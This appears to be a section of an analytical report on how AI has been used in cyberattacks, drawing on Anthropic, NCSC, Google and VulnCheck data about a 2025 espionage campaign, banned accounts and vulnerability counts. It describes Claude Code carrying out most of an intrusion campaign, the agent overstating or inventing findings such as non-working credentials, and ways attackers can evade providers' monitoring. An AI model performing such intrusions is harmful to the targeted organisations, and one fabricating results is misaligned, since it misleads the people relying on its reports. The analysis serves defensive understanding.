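Later evidence fits the idea that the quality of the messages was not the main bottleneck in phishing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to register domains, set up servers, send the e-mails and watch for victims who had fallen for them. An AI agent that does all this removes obstacles that better-written messages would not. However, this was a single, skilled group, and Anthropic picked its cases because they were unusual.

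*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that phishing also became slightly less common among the attackers Anthropic caught, falling by 8.6% between the two halves of the year ending in March 2026. Criminals may still have been using AI for phishing elsewhere, since almost any model, including one that runs on their own computer, can write a convincing e-mail.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

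In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation by a group that it believes works for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, banned the group's accounts and notified the affected organisations.

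Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, exploiting weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, for example to approve an attack or decide which data to take. In one stage, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. These figures don't measure how much each part of the work mattered, and the people's small share included most of the important decisions.

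The AI also made mistakes that people had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as a major discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A capture-the-flag test gives little idea of how much such mistakes slow an attacker down, because the automatic scoring rejects a wrong flag, while a real attacker has to spend time finding out that a stolen password is useless.

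Nothing in tests from that period suggested that a model could do so much of a real operation. No publicly released model could complete The Last Ones in 2025. In RAND's trial, which began the month Anthropic detected the campaign, nearly everyone failed the two harder attack chains, even with a chatbot. But those tests covered a model working alone and non-experts asking for advice. The espionage group had skilled staff and had built software that let Claude run standard security tools and keep track of a long operation. The group also had 30 targets and didn't need to get into all of them.

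Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI, so the case can't show how much AI improved its results. The clearest gain was in staff time. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale, but a campaign by a well-funded state group is weak evidence for that.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the activity on each account to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK.

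Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds (560) used it to write malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Using an agent was already normal, since 80% had used Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues also gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. The share who scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Most risk formulas multiply such factors, which would give an attacker with no known victim a score of zero. The researchers added them to keep those cases visible. Their score therefore indicates how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

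The rise of 23 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the accounts were split evenly between the two periods. A more serious possibility is that Anthropic caught different kinds of accounts in each period, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Somebody who runs a whole operation through an agent leaves more detail than somebody who asks a few questions, so the sample may contain too many of the more dangerous users.

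Guru and colleagues also cite a change in what attackers asked for. Searches for user accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests to develop attack tools and other resources fell by 12%. This supports the view that attackers were using AI later in their operations, but not the researchers' further claim that more attackers were using AI, because the mix of cases can change without the total rising.

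Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the most skilled attackers used only a few more techniques than the least skilled, about 20 on average compared with about 16. The Chinese espionage group received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, the same number as many attackers with medium scores. It stood out because its software let the model link many steps together. Short tests that each cover one technique would probably have missed this.

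By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that this way of working had spread from one state-backed group to every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals acting alone. In one case, suspected members of an extortion gang broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

All the cyber cases in that report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says their safeguards greatly limit harmful use. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers who were succeeding with weaker models also had little need to get past the safeguards.

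### From a quiet summer to a "marked rise"

None of this had led to an obvious surge in serious attacks by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave that figure and said the rate had been fairly steady since the previous October. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but on 22 September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

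Figures Google published eight days later look more worrying. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Google thought attackers were mainly getting faster at exploiting serious flaws that were already public, and saw no flood of new zero-days.

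These two reports are compatible. The number of flaws disclosed each month had doubled since January, so exploitation could rise and still lag behind patching. The number of exploited flaws can also rise without an equal rise in the number of attacks.

In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software that was built for authorised security testing and lets an AI agent carry out an attack. They combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some of the attacks the NCSC saw caused downtime and others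 gave the attackers a foothold for further activity.

None of the weaknesses were new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The NCSC still considered the agents an increase in capability because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. It thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might be harder to detect.

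This matches an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems that lacked security fixes. The size of the increase is harder to judge because the news coverage gives no figure. Some of the increase may come from investigators learning to recognise these tools.

### Counting flaws and exploited flaws

The number of known software flaws grew much faster than any measure of exploitation. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count reached 97,664 the next morning, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's Glasswing accounts for only about 0.5% of the year's total, which means many others must be using AI to find flaws.

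VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws exploited stayed near 1.4%, which means that the number of exploited flaws grew about as fast as the total. If the share were 1.4% in both years, the counts above would imply about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,370 by mid-November 2026.

The number of exploited flaws can rise while the share of published flaws that are exploited falls. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that this share had come down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. In the first half of 2026, 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months, and 10% more were newly exploited. The share therefore fell by about a quarter, even though defenders had more exploited flaws to deal with.

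| What the count covers | Earlier period | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 48,150 in all of 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November | Cornelißen |
| Flaws newly listed as exploited | about 450 in July–December 2025 | 495 in January–June | Garrity |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited, as counted by Google | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 in January–August | Greig |

VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in a period by the number published in the same period. Because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after publication, this figure is not the chance that they will exploit a new flaw. CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%.

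Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of software flaws, does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, because that share can fall even if attackers are just as active as before. More organisations can now register flaws, which increases the number published without making anyone less safe.

Garrity's best evidence against a surge is the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, almost the same as his figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. So the large increase in new flaws had not yet given attackers many more that they could use quickly. His data end in June, however, before the rise that the NCSC reported.

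Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws that researchers found with AI than other flaws. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%. This figure doesn't show how often attackers themselves use AI, because an attacker can use an AI agent to exploit a flaw that a person discovered years ago.

These counts also record each flaw only once, however many times attackers use it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days on decoy systems running patient-records software. Those attacks would add at most eight to a count of exploited flaws. If AI lets criminals attack ten times as many organisations through the same old flaws, the number of exploited flaws might hardly change. The rise reported by the NCSC could therefore be real but barely visible in any row of the table.

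### Why harm and test scores come apart

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 show how a weak test result can give false reassurance. A test on a single network measures whether a model can break into that network, while a criminal can try thousands of organisations and profit from the few that are badly protected. For this kind of attack, the cost of trying easy targets matters more than how hard a target the model can beat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap model can break into only 1 in 200 organisations. It would probably fail every attempt at a well-defended test network, but a gang that used it against 10,000 organisations would get into about 50.

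A dangerous AI ability may not cause visible harm soon after it appears. After the quiet summer, someone could have concluded in September that AI had not helped attackers, but they would have had to reconsider by the end of November. Attackers needed working tools as well as capable models, and once someone published those tools, others could use them without building their own.

However, the autumn rise does not confirm the warnings about Mythos Preview. Anthropic was mainly worried about a model that could build new exploits, whereas the NCSC saw agents exploiting known weaknesses. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so the attackers' models in September would at best have matched the leading models of February to May. The NCSC reported nothing to suggest that the attackers needed even that much ability.

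The autumn rise in attacks fits two of the explanations for the calm after Mythos Preview. It fits slow adoption because it came late, and patching because it hit poorly maintained systems. Another explanation, that safeguards were holding attackers back, is still largely untested, because testing it would require attackers to have an equally strong model without those safeguards.

### What the record misses

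AI companies have the most detailed evidence of misuse, because they can see what users ask their models to do. But each company sees only its own customers' activity, and an attacker can split an operation across several companies' models so that no company sees all of it. Companies also can't monitor open-weight models that attackers run themselves. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that attackers will move to open-weight models as those models improve, or if the safeguards on closed models become too restrictive.

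A company's records could then show less misuse while the total was growing. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, 80% of them use the company's hosted model, and the company catches half of those. It bans 400 accounts. If the number of attackers later triples but only 20% use the hosted model, the company, still catching half, bans 300 accounts, a quarter fewer than before.

Investigators can also study an attack after it happens, but they often can't tell whether AI was involved. They look for clues such as traces in malicious code or a pace that no person could match. An attacker can remove or fake some of these clues, and AI may get better at doing so. Many victims never investigate closely enough to find them. The US Department of Justice found that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to the police. Victims and the firms they hire usually keep the details private.

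Noisy attacks are easier to find than quiet ones, so the known cases may not be typical. The NCSC based its conclusion that AI agents are easy to detect on detected attacks. A careful state group using a stronger model might have gone unnoticed.

A study of online forums from January to July 2025 found criminals debating which models to use and generally doubting that AI was much help. This fits the slow adoption that Lukošiūtė and Swanda considered, but the evidence is now old, and skilled attackers rarely discuss their methods on such forums.

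The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws also has gaps. It included none of the eight flaws in Baines's study, even though attackers had used all eight against VulnCheck's decoys. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoys, and only 12 of those were in the catalogue.

The organisations that hold the data also have commercial interests. VulnCheck sells information about flaws, Anthropic sells the models whose misuse it reports, and each decides what to publish. Governments could depend less on them by collecting their own evidence and pooling signs of attacks from AI companies, cloud platforms and others that run infrastructure for AI agents, as *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recommends. It also suggests decoys designed to attract AI agents and draw out information about them. Decoys record attacks even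 if no victim notices or reports one, and they can detect agents that run on an attacker's own computers, but they can't show how many real organisations the same attackers broke into.
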